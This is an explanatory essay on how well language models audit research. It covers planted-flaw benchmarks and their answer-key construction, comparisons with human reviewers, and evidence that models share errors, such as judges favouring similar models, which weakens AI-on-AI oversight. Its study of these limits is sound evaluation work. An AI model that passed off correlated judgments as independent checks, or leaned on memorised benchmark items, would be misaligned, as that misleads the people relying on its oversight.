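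Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples. Common instruction datasets contain very few answers in which the writer notices and corrects a mistake. When Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections, the blind spot shrank by 76%. Tsui argues that such examples are scarce because people prefer polished answers. If so, models have inherited this weakness from what human text leaves out. The training result supports the link between the examples and the blind spot, but it doesn't test whether people's preference for polished answers caused the shortage.

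These mistakes were planted, so most weren't ones the model would have made by itself. Tsui also took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This suggests that a model auditing other people's work will usually miss the errors that it makes itself for lack of knowledge.

The figure includes only corrected answers, though, and an auditor can be useful by flagging a mistake it can't fix. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models revised their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones on questions with definite answers. Their accuracy hardly improved, so they had some idea which answers were wrong but not how to correct them. On a more subjective task, they revised wrong answers about as often as right ones, or slightly more often.

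A model can carry information about its errors that it doesn't use. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of a small Qwen model. Given one correct and one incorrect piece of the model's reasoning, the classifier would pick out the incorrect one about 95% of the time, compared with about 82% for checking whether five separate answers agreed.

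A model can therefore make an error that it is able to recognise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected spin almost perfectly, yet spin inflated its ratings. A model may make an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because nothing prompted it to use that knowledge. The difference matters a great deal, but the model's mistakes alone don't show which reason applies. Asking the model directly about the error helps to tell, but a correct answer doesn't show that it would raise the problem in an ordinary audit. Some models acting as reviewers also name a flaw and then excuse it.

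## How often do model auditors catch a flawed research method?

To measure how often a model notices a bad method, researchers need work whose flaws they already know. Real flaws are hard to collect. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao et al., 2025) points out that notes on withdrawn papers often don't identify the exact error, and that a team annotating real errors by hand collected only 91, in 83 papers.

Many teams therefore use a *planted-flaw test*, in which they put a known error into sound work and see whether an auditor finds it. A typical test works like this:

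1. The team collects papers that passed peer review, so that few serious errors are likely to be there already.
2. A language model edits each paper to introduce an error and records what it changed. That record is the answer key.
3. Further checks throw out edits that are trivial or that odd wording gives away.
4. The auditor reads the altered version without the key.
5. Another language model, or a program, compares the auditor's findings with the key.

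Scores from different tests aren't directly comparable, because the tests give auditors different tasks. An auditor that may flag ten passages will find more errors than one that may flag three, and one that flagged everything would find them all. Auditors also usually get no credit for reporting a real flaw that was already in the paper, rather than one added for the test.

How often auditors catch an error also depends on what kind it is. Suppose an abstract reports that a program runs 2.5 times as fast as before, but the results table gives 2.25. Anyone who compares the two numbers will find the error, even if they know nothing about research. But if the paper is consistent and the experiment still can't support the claim, the auditor has to know that the method is wrong.

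### Pairs of experiments with one flaw between them

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test made up almost entirely of methodological errors. It contains 1,858 pairs of proposals for machine-learning experiments, drawn from 981 papers that three leading conferences selected for prominent presentation. One proposal in each pair describes an experiment from one of the papers, and the other is the same proposal with a single flaw added.

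Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the work of constructing the proposals. It listed the facts of one important experiment, such as the data, the procedure and the controls, and turned the list into a proposal. It then planned a flaw and edited the proposal to include it. The typical proposal is about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changed 2% of the text, or about 20 words.

Each pair then had to pass several automatic checks. The edit had to change the experiment that researchers would run, not just its description. A reader had to be able to detect the flaw without seeing the original paper. The team also removed pairs that some models had solved, so the remaining ones are harder than a random selection of planted flaws.

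A practice item that the team wrote for its human checkers illustrates such a flaw. In the altered design, the researchers tune their program's settings directly on the test set, the examples meant to measure how well the finished program works. In a hypothetical case, they try 20 settings on a test of 500 questions, and each setting gives a program that is really 80% accurate. Luck moves each score up or down by a couple of percentage points. The researchers will report the best of the 20 scores, which will be about 83% on average if the scores vary independently.

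Rechecking the sums won't expose the problem here, just as it won't when someone averages the averages. The researchers should have chosen the settings on separate data and used the test set once, at the end. The practice item also includes the phrase "Following established best practices" as a decoy, which sounds rigorous but changes nothing about the experiment.

Information leaks like this one make up only 2.8% of the planted flaws. The largest group, at 20.5%, changes another factor along with the one under study, so nobody can tell which caused the result. Other flaws give one method more tuning than its rival, measure something other than what the claim is about, or remove the situation in which the method should help.

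### Credit only for being right twice

The model reads the research question and both designs, then picks the more methodologically sound one. It does this twice, with the order of the designs reversed the second time, and gets credit only if it picks correctly both times. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, and always picking the first design would score 0.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it answered, but it declined to answer 7.8% of them in at least one order. Opus 4.6, which had written the flaws, scored only about 43%.

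Ebadian and colleagues also report accuracy when each order counts separately, which makes it possible to work out how often a model's choice depended on the order:

right in one order only = 2 × (accuracy counting each order separately − accuracy requiring both)

Opus 4.6 was right in only one order on about 46% of pairs (2 × (66% − 43%)) and wrong in both orders on about 11%. Opus 5 was right in only one order on 16% to 20% of pairs and wrong in both on 2% to 6%. Failing to see anything wrong with the altered design is therefore a fairly small part of the problem, especially for the best models.

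A model that is right in only one order might be guessing. To check, the team had another model, Opus 4.7, compare the reasoning behind 8,781 such successes with the answer key. In 85.5% of them, the reasoning identified the planted flaw and correctly explained why it was a flaw. In nearly all the rest, it criticised the right part of the design for a different reason. Only eight cases contained no relevant criticism. Two judges from other companies marked a sample of the same cases and mostly agreed, though one was more lenient.

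The successes came more often when the model read the sound design first. Ebadian and colleagues suggest that reading the flawed design first distorts how the model then judges the sound one, but they say they have no clear explanation. Several models also wrote longer reasoning and reported less confidence when the sound design came second, even on pairs they judged correctly in both orders.

More reasoning raised accuracy in every model whose effort the team could adjust, although the gains shrank at higher settings. The extra reasoning didn't make up for a weaker model, since Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most of the other models at their highest.

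### Are the planted flaws really flaws?

Opus 4.6 wrote the flaws and did most of the automatic checking, so some of the flaws may not be real. The team had 92 people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 pairs of designs, with one reviewer per pair. Each reviewer first chose the better design, then saw the answer and judged whether the flaw was real and serious enough to make the altered design clearly worse.

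The team judged 166 of the 210 flaws valid, or 79%. The sample had a disproportionate number of pairs that strong models had failed. Of the pairs that three top models had all missed, 66% were valid, compared with 93% of those that all three had solved. After weighting the groups by their share of the whole test, the team estimated that 86% of its pairs are valid, plus or minus about five points.

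If the estimate is right, Opus 5's accuracy on the valid pairs must be between about 74% and 91%. It is probably above 77.9%, because invalid pairs are more common among those that strong models get wrong. In most of the rejected pairs, the reviewers agreed the method had changed but thought the new version was a legitimate alternative, or that its validity depended on details the proposal didn't give. Questions about research methods don't always have a single right answer, and sometimes researchers can only settle a choice by running both experiments.

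Before seeing the answers, the reviewers picked the original design 59% of the time, even though the software highlighted the differences. Ebadian and colleagues warn against treating this figure as a measure of human ability, because the sample was unusually hard and the reviewers could also answer "unclear". A planted-flaw test can show that people and models miss the same flaws only if both take it under the same conditions.

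### Common practice as proof

The team read the models' reasoning in cases where they chose the flawed design, and found seven recurring failures.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Convention as validity | Treats a common practice as a sound one |
| Echoing a rationale | Repeats the altered design's own justification as if it were evidence |
| Specificity as rigour | Takes added detail or openness as a sign of correctness |
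| Failure to weigh flaws | Criticises both designs without working out which problem is decisive |
| Self-contradiction | Condemns a choice in one order and defends it in the other |
| Misapplied principle | Uses a real rule of method in the wrong place or the wrong direction |
| Hallucination | Relies on a supposed memory of the original paper |

In one case where the model contradicted itself, the altered design left certain failures out of a win rate. The model called the omission a red flag when it saw the original design first, but praised it when it saw the original second. If a hypothetical system failed to finish 40 of 100 tasks and won 45 of the other 60, excluding the failures would raise its win rate from 45% to 75%.

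In another case, a model preferred a design that leaked some of the answers because the leak was openly disclosed, which is good practice but doesn't fix the experiment.

The closest thing in these results to a direct sign of an inherited methodological error is that a model treated common practice as evidence of validity. In the published example, an experiment on software that learns to act from images, the model credited the altered design with following common practice in the field and criticised the original as less standard. Training on thousands of papers teaches a model what researchers usually do. If the model takes this as proof that a method is sound, it will approve any mistake that is common enough, and human reviewers are likely to miss the same mistakes.

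This evidence has serious limits. Ebadian and colleagues don't report how often each failure occurred, so convention may account for many of the wrong choices or only a few. A model's stated reasons also may not be what caused its choice. And the test may over-represent persuasive flaws, because the team removed pairs that some models found easy, and a flaw that looks like normal practice is more likely to remain after that filtering.

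Relying on common practice, like judging an argument by its conclusion, is a sensible shortcut. Most standard methods became standard because they work, so someone with no time to examine a method does better to trust the usual one than to pick at random. The shortcut fails when the auditor's job is to decide whether the usual method works in a particular case. Even when it fails, the results don't show whether the model learned it from human text or, say, from raters who preferred conventional answers.

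### Telling the model what to look for

If a model knows that a choice is a flaw and still approves the design, a hint might be enough to correct it. The team tried four changes to the prompt on 896 hard pairs, those that at least one of three strong models had failed:

- telling the model that one design contained a planted flaw, and asking which
- also naming the type of flaw, such as data leakage
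- supplying critiques of both designs, sorted by severity, without mentioning that anyone had altered either
- combining all of this

The two models the team compared in detail, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both did better when they were told there was a flaw. Naming its type produced the largest further gain for both. The critiques also helped, more so for Opus 4.7, which did best with everything combined. Gemini gained nothing more once it was told the type.

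Some of the improvement over the ordinary prompt may be luck. The team had selected these pairs because strong models failed them, so a second attempt with the same prompt might also have gone better. Luck doesn't explain why naming the type of flaw helped more than saying that one existed.

Ebadian and colleagues conclude that models often detect a problem but give it too little weight compared with qualities such as detail and openness. The results with hints are consistent with this, because a model that rated a flaw as minor has good reason to reconsider when it is told that the flaw was put there on purpose.

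But a model given the type of flaw also learns where to search, which would help even if it hadn't noticed the flaw. The critiques are also ambiguous, because they both point out problems and rank them. Better evidence that models notice flaws but misjudge their weight comes from the pairs they got right in only one order. In those pairs, the model explained the flaw correctly without any hint, but accepted the same flaw when the designs were swapped.

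Outside a test, nobody can tell the auditor which type of flaw to expect. A user could ask about each type in turn, but this would probably produce false alarms. The experiment couldn't measure how often, because every pair of designs contained a planted flaw. The model knew this, so it never had to decide whether a flaw was present at all.

### One design at a time

An auditor normally sees only one version of a study. To approximate this, the team had models score each proposal's soundness from 0 to 100 without seeing the other version in its pair. Each model scored each proposal three times, and a pair counted as correct if the sound version had the higher average. Ties counted as half correct, so guessing would give 50%.

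Opus 5 again did best, with 68.8% of 1,000 pairs correct, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.6%. Every model scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower than when it could compare the designs. The fair comparison is with the accuracy that counts each order separately, because guessing also gives 50% there. Each model's successes under the two methods were only weakly correlated (0.17 to 0.26). Giving the models a marking scheme written for each experiment didn't close the gap.

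The 68.8% is based on scores, so it isn't the share of flaws that Opus 5 found. The two proposals in a pair differ by about 20 words and share all their other weaknesses, which also affect the score. A model might notice the planted flaw, list it among several concerns, and still give both versions the same score. It might do much better if it had to list a design's flaws instead of scoring it. The result is more worrying for people who use such scores to rank proposals or choose experiments.

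### Finding one error in a whole paper

An auditor has far more to search in a full paper. In *FLAWS*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro planted errors in papers accepted by a 2025 machine-learning conference, producing 713 paper-error pairs. Each error undermined one of the paper's main claims. The auditor had to rank the passages most likely to contain a serious error, and succeeded if the planted error was among them.

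| Model | Found in its top 3 passages | Found in its top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 16.3% | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | 16.3% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.6% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.7% | 19.8% |

GPT-5's score doubled when it was scored on ten guesses instead of three, so in about half of its successes it had listed at least three other passages ahead of the planted error. It evidently had some trouble ranking the problems it found. Some of the higher-ranked passages may have contained real errors, since accepted papers can have them too, but the scoring counts those passages as misses.

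All five models are now well behind the best models, and nobody seems to have published results on this test for the strongest 2026 models. The 39.1% can't be compared with Opus 5's 77.9%, because the two designs in *Tampered ML* differ in only a few words and the model hardly has to search.

*PaperAudit-Bench* (Tu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) inserted more than ten errors into each of 220 papers. The errors were of eight kinds, including faulty methods, exaggerated claims and missing ethical disclosures. On a subset of 46 papers, GPT-5 found 51.4% of the errors in a single pass, the most of any model. It found 62% when it reviewed each paper section by section with a summary of the whole paper available. Nearly all the models ran without extended reasoning, so they might have found more errors with it.

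Models found faults in a paper's method more easily than they found subtle exaggeration, which is some evidence that they aren't particularly bad at noticing errors of method. But when a flaw is introduced by editing one part of a long paper, traces of the original method can remain elsewhere. An auditor can then get credit for finding the flaw by noticing the mismatch, even if it doesn't recognize that the method is bad.

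Tu and colleagues also found that a model's reports were often more accurate on errors that the same model had planted. Being able to write an error seems to help a model spot it, although Opus 4.6 did badly on the flaws it had planted in *Tampered ML*, possibly because easy pairs were removed.

### Altered numbers, reversed statements and faulty logic

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, two open models found only 12.1% of the planted errors when they weren't prompted to check for them. This is little evidence of how well models catch errors of method, because the 145 planted errors were mostly altered numbers, reversed statements and wrong descriptions of figures, and each manuscript still contained the evidence that contradicted them.

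Working from the text alone, Pixtral-Large found 36% of the altered numbers, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B found 1%. Neither found any of the reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth in a paper whose tables show it rising. Adding the figures made detection worse. Both models also gave every group of papers an average score of at least 7 out of 10, including rejected papers that human reviewers had scored at 3.4.

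A model that misses a reversed trend has failed to compare two passages, which could happen whatever it had learned about research methods. Some of the edits do resemble methodological errors. One changes a sentence about training and testing on separate data to describe using the same data for both, which would invalidate a real experiment. But the setup section still describes separate data, so an auditor could flag the sentence either because the method is wrong or because the two passages contradict each other.

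Dycke and Gurevych (2026), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, studied a closer relative of an error of method, a paper whose claims don't follow from its results. They used nearly 150 full papers and worked in four steps:

1. Extract the paper's research logic, the chain from its results to its interpretations and claims.
2. Make one kind of edit that breaks the chain and another that leaves it sound.
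3. Have automatic reviewing systems write reviews of the edited papers.
4. Compare the reviews.

The harmless edits serve as a control, because almost any change to a paper may change the review a little. If the reviewer responds to broken logic, its review should change more than it does after harmless rewording. Dycke and Gurevych found that the flaws had no significant effect on the reviews.

The reviewers may have noticed some of the flaws despite the nonsignificant result. According to Xi and colleagues, the test measured how much the reviews shifted towards discussing soundness, and the systems weren't asked to look for errors. A review that mentioned the flaw in one sentence might barely have affected this measure. Xi and colleagues also cite earlier work in which GPT-4 struggled to find planted flaws when asked to review a paper, but did better when asked specifically for errors.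 So the result is good evidence that an automatic review is a poor safeguard against faulty logic, but much weaker evidence that the underlying models can't recognise it.

In the audit of Qwen and Pixtral-Large, the models caught invalid statistical claims more often than any other error. Pixtral-Large found 67% of them from the text alone, and Qwen found 28%. In the published example, the team added a p-value of 0.08 to a sentence saying that a new method "significantly outperforms" an older one. An auditor can catch this error just by knowing the 0.05 threshold, so even a model that wrongly treats 0.049 and 0.051 as fundamentally different would catch it.

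## Do model auditors miss the same errors as the people they check?

Claude Opus 5 failed to pick the sounder design in about a fifth of the pairs in *Tampered ML*, and GPT-5 missed more than half of the errors in *FLAWS*. These rates measure how many flaws a model misses but not which ones. A person and a model working together would miss very little if the person caught the flaws the model missed, but adding the model helps much less if people miss the same ones.

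### What a detection rate leaves out

Suppose a set of papers contains 100 flaws, of which people miss 40 and a model misses 30. The number of flaws that both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 30.

| | Misses unrelated | Misses related |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss the flaw | 12 | 24 |
| Only people miss it | 28 | 16 |
| Only the model misses it | 18 | 6 |
| Both catch it | 42 | 54 |

The model catches 70 of the 100 flaws whether or not its misses are related to people's. When they are related, it misses 24 of the 40 flaws that people miss (60%) and only 6 of the 60 that people catch (10%). A journal that added this model to its human reviewers would then still miss 24 flaws, twice as many as if the misses were unrelated.

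Counting how often people and the model agree doesn't solve the problem, because accurate reviewers agree a lot anyway. Two reviewers who are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will both be right or both be wrong in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure that corrects for this:

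error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the table, chance alone gives 54% agreement (42 + 12 flaws), so unrelated misses score 0. Related misses give 78% agreement and a score of (0.78 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.52. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to every option.

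A positive score doesn't show that people and the model follow the same bad rule, since some flaws are simply harder to find. Suppose 50 of the 100 flaws are hard to find and the rest are easy. People miss 35 of the hard ones and 5 of the easy ones, while the model misses 25 and 5. Even if their misses are unrelated within each group, both will miss about 18 of the same flaws, rather than the 12 expected from their overall miss rates. The journal has the same problem whatever the cause, but more time might help a reviewer find a hard flaw and won't help one who thinks the method is fine.

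### Errors that got past human reviewers

Models don't miss everything that people miss, since they find many errors in papers that have passed peer review. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker from GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers from three leading machine-learning venues. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper.

The researchers then examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%). They chose the 60 from papers in which the checker had flagged something potentially serious, so the percentage might differ for other papers. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but the researchers judged that 86 could affect a paper's results or mislead its readers. In a separate test, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them.

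About 54% of the flags in the 2,500 papers concerned mathematics, a category that runs from typing errors in equations to invalid proofs. Some of these were errors of method. In one paper, the researchers treated the logarithm of an integral as the integral of the logarithm. For ordinary sums, the same false rule would make log(10 + 100) equal to log 10 + log 100, but in base 10 the first is about 2.04 and the second is 3. The checker caught the error with the integral but rated it minor, while the person who reviewed the flag considered it serious. The checker also underrated the seriousness of a false rule about multiplying matrices.

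The checker was instructed to ignore choices of experimental design, so the results can't show whether it would notice a badly designed experiment. The researchers recognised 263 of the errors it found once it had pointed them out, so people were capable of seeing them. The original reviewers may never have had time to work through the formulas. A model that finds what a hurried reviewer missed is useful, but a careful reviewer might have found the same errors.

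*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) examines a flawed experiment from a published paper about a program that recognises people's gestures in drone video, for use in rescues. Six people performed the gestures. The researchers trained the program on 90% of the data, tested it on the other 10%, and reported about 99% accuracy.

One paper tested its program on 10% of the data collected from six people. If they contributed equally, each supplied about 17% of the data, so the test set was too small to hold all of one person's data, and everyone in it must also have been in the training set. The program may have learned how these six people move, and its score doesn't show how well it would do with a stranger. Varga gave the paper to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all six blamed this kind of data leakage.

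This is a real methodological error, and the paper's reviewers had let it through. But Varga's prompt asked specifically whether the results were free of data leakage, and naming the type of flaw helped models considerably in *Tampered ML*. Varga also didn't include a sound paper to check for false alarms. The models were applying a rule that the field already accepts. Leakage is a well-known error, and Varga cites a survey that found it in hundreds of studies.

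### How many of the errors were errors of method?

Another source of real errors is papers whose authors have admitted a mistake. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 83 such papers into a test called SPOT. The papers contain 91 errors, each of which led to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors in a single attempt and 37.8% in at least one of four attempts.

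Only 6.1% of o3's flags on SPOT matched a listed error, far below the 83.2% in Bianchi and colleagues' test. This is partly because SPOT counts any unlisted flag as false, whereas Bianchi and colleagues had a person check each one. Son and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that models found real errors missing from the list. That is a little hard to reconcile with Bianchi and colleagues' average of nearly five flags per machine-learning paper, most of them apparently correct, though the two tests used different papers and models.

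Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, tested models on 245 papers whose authors had withdrawn them from the preprint site arXiv with a note explaining the error. Models could report up to five problems per paper, and a problem counted as a match only if two judge models agreed that it was the one in the authors' note. o3 identified the error in 48% of papers when given the PDF and 51% when given the source text. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only judge, o3's score on the PDFs would have been 80%, so the result depends heavily on how strict the matching is.

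The table shows how much of this evidence concerns errors of method.

| Test | Errors | Errors of method among them |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 263 confirmed mistakes | Some false mathematical rules, number unknown; experimental design excluded |
| Varga | 1 paper with leakage | 1 |
| Son and colleagues | 91 | Up to 6 in statistics or experimental set-up, plus some of the 37 in equations and proofs |
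| Zhang and Abernethy | 245 papers | Unknown; 52% of the papers are in mathematics |

The rest of SPOT consists of 27 duplicated images, 18 sets of figures that don't match and 3 mislabelled materials. A model could therefore miss all six errors in statistics and experimental set-up and still find 93% of the benchmark's errors. The models in the SPOT and withdrawal tests date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher, but their scores would have the same limitation.

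Models catch many errors that authors and reviewers missed, including a few errors of method. This evidence doesn't show whether models are also more likely to miss the errors that people find hardest to see.

### Models share errors with one another

Much of the evidence on shared errors comes from comparing models with other models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

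Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If 80% of those who get a question wrong choose one option and 10% choose each of the other two, two unrelated test-takers who both get it wrong will match 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²). The 60% could therefore come from well-designed wrong options that would mislead models and people alike.

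The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even when the models came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Better models may be converging on the same faults, but mistakes in the answer key could also contribute. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 questions, and good models answer all 20 correctly. Scoring against the key would count those answers as shared errors. They would make up 20 of a strong model's 50 errors, but at most 20 of a weak model's 300.

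A model that grades another model's work is likely to accept a wrong answer it would have given itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers as the key and found that this inflated the scores of less accurate models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without a key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. All nine judges favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

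The same pattern appears in much newer models that mark work against a list of criteria. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary language models with Jev, a cheaper model that returns only a probability for each permitted answer. The material included student essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies that people had already marked. On the errors that Jev was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were unrelated.

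This experiment counts any departure from the human marks as an "error", so the people don't make the errors that the models share. On all seven sets of material with graded scales, the models agreed more with each other than with the human markers. For essays by language learners, average agreement was 0.38 between models and 0.18 between models and people, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The people may have followed marking conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. On six of the seven sets, Jev and all the language models gave lower marks than the people did.

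Models can agree with each other and still disagree with people. If five models approve a paper, the last four approvals may add little evidence, but that doesn't make a human review any less valuable. A human reviewer is more useful than a sixth model where the models share faults that people don't have.

### The wrong circle

In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers independently write a program to the same specification, then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. The programs often failed on the same inputs. Engineers had hoped that independently written programs would fail on different inputs, so that a majority vote would almost always be right.

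Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been unrelated.

Many of the faulty programs contained the same mistake. Part of the task was to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. The programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle over 90 degrees, but they differ greatly if the triangle is flat. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle that contains them has a radius of 5, while the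 circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program that uses the second circle can calculate its radius correctly and still give the wrong answer that the points don't fit in a circle of radius 6.

Like averaging the averages, the rule often gives the right answer, and repeating the arithmetic won't reveal the fault. Using a different programming language or a different company's agent didn't reliably prevent it. Three programs with this fault would agree on the wrong answer, so a majority vote among them wouldn't catch it. Still, 27 of the 48 programs never failed.

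People had trouble with the same kind of task. Ron and colleagues report that most of the shared failures in the 1986 experiment came from a small number of faults, mainly in geometry. They didn't check whether the people's and the agents' programs failed on the same inputs.

Even that comparison wouldn't show whether people and agents had used the same bad rule. When Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the faults in the human-written programs, they found that some came from apparently different mistakes in logic but caused failures on the same inputs. Certain special cases were difficult for several parts of the solution at once.

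### People and models on the same papers

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the closest comparison of people and models as reviewers. The team collected the original human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts as first submitted. Forty-five scientists then judged 2,960 separate criticisms. The team used another model, which they had checked against human judgments, to identify criticisms that made the same point.

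On average, one model raised 27.1% of the criticisms that a given human reviewer had made, about the same as the 25.8% that a second human reviewer raised. All three models together raised 46.3%, so more than half of the human criticisms appeared in none of the models' reviews. Of the models' criticisms, 26% appeared in no human review, and the scientists considered about 82% of these correct.

The models' reviews resembled each other more than the people's did. When the team paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another, 20.9% of the pairs from two models made the same point, compared with 5.1% for a model and a person and 3.4% for two people. Part of this gap arises because shorter reviews can reach higher percentages. Two identical reviews with four distinct criticisms each produce 16 pairs, of which 4, or 25%, match. Two identical reviews with nine each produce 81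 pairs, of which 9, or 11%, match. The models could make at most five criticisms, while the people averaged nearly nine. The models probably do overlap more than people, but by less than the sixfold difference in the percentages.

None of this reveals how many flaws everyone missed, because nobody knows the full list of flaws in a real paper. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake, and their standard method shows why it is hard to solve here. They catch and mark some fish, make a second catch, and see how many are already marked. For flaws, the calculation is:

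estimated total = (flaws people catch × flaws the model catches) ÷ flaws both catch

In the example with 100 flaws, people find 60 and the model finds 70. If their misses are unrelated, both find the same 42 flaws, and the estimated total is (60 × 70) ÷ 42 = 100, which is correct. Together they have found 88 different flaws, so 12 remain. If their misses are related, both find the same 54 flaws, and the estimate falls to (60 × 70) ÷ 54, or about 78. Together they have found 76, so only two appear to remain, when 24 actually do. The method works only if the misses are unrelated, and greater overlap between them makes the audit look more complete than it is.

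*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a smaller comparison, also found that people and models noticed different things when they appraised the same papers on microbes and cancer. A human evaluator found four errors in how results were analysed or presented. GPT-5 found only one of those, a miscalculated percentage, but also found three that the human had missed. These numbers are very small, and miscalculating a percentage is an error in applying a method. When asked about the papers' limitations, the models tended to name the same ones as each other, while the experts named different ones.

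The largest same-item comparison, *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), used pairs of abstracts in which only one version gave the correct result. The models picked the right version 81.4% of the time on average, and the neuroscientists 63.4%. The researchers then ranked the pairs by difficulty for each group. The average rank correlation was 0.75 between two models but only 0.15 between a model and the people. The true correlation between models and people may be somewhat higher, because luck affects how hard each pair appears for people, which lowers the measured correlation.

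Models may also use cues that people don't. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that language models did equally well with scientific text written forwards and backwards, though neuroscientists would struggle to read the backwards text. Such a difference in how models and people reach their answers could help explain why different questions are hard for each.

People and models make more similar mistakes in everyday reasoning. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 46 open models and gives examples of individual problems on which models and people were inconsistent in similar ways, including prompts that differed by a single word. These mistakes, like the human-like errors on syllogisms and p-values, come from tasks in which models solve problems themselves. A model can recognise errors it makes, so similar mistakes in solving problems don't show that models and people miss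 the same errors when auditing.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, argues that models inherited their forecasting biases from people. Three older models and a community of human forecasters had predicted real events, and Spiro averaged each group's errors by topic, such as health or economics. For questions settled before ChatGPT's release, the two sets of averages had a correlation of 0.87 across five topics (p = 0.053). For later questions, the correlation was −0.28. Five topics are too few to establish a resemblance, and a resemblance wouldn't show where the models' biases came from.

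Spiro also reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors on 568 individual questions. Because Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome, a high correlation can reflect a shared lack of information rather than a shared bias. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, since both would be 50 points too low whenever an event happened and 50 points too high whenever it didn't.

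Nobody seems to have given people and current models the same papers with known methodological errors, under the same conditions, and published which errors each group missed. Existing comparisons suggest that people and models often miss different things, but they don't provide the data needed to fill in the table of 100 flaws for methodological errors.

### Errors that everyone accepts

Even that experiment would leave out an important class of errors, those that the whole field accepts. A planted-flaw test treats the published work as sound and the altered version as flawed, so it would count any such error in the published work as sound.

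Suppose all researchers in a field choose a program's settings on the test set, which inflates their results. To test model auditors, designers take a published experiment with this error and add a different flaw to a copy of it. A model can get full marks by finding the added flaw, even if it misses the field's usual error. Flagging the usual error earns no credit, and a model that does so may lose marks if it concludes that both versions are equally bad. If the alteration happened to correct the usual error, the answer key would list the better design as the flawed one.

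*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* altered one claim of significance, for example, by adding a p-value of 0.08. The unaltered sentence would still count as sound even if the original researchers had made five comparisons and reported only the best one.

Using real errors doesn't remove this limit. Son and colleagues included an error only if the paper's authors had acknowledged it, and left out disputes that a field hadn't settled. Zhang and Abernethy relied on authors' withdrawal notes. These choices make the answer keys more reliable, but they restrict the tests to errors that somebody eventually recognised.

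Expert judgment has a similar effect. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, one of the main reasons scientists rejected models' criticisms was that the models had a poor grasp of a subfield's methodological conventions. The scientists were probably right in most cases, since outsiders often misunderstand why specialists work as they do. But if a convention were itself a methodological error, a model that correctly criticised it would probably score lower than one that accepted it.

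Models can depart from what most experts believe. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how to arrange points on a plane so that as many pairs as possible are the same distance apart. He thought an arrangement much like a square grid was best, and for decades most mathematicians agreed. The Indian Express' *AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here's why this matters beyond mathematics* describes how, in May 2026, an OpenAI model found a family of arrangements that does better. Thomas Bloom, one of nine mathematicians who verified the result, had expected a proof that Erdős was right.

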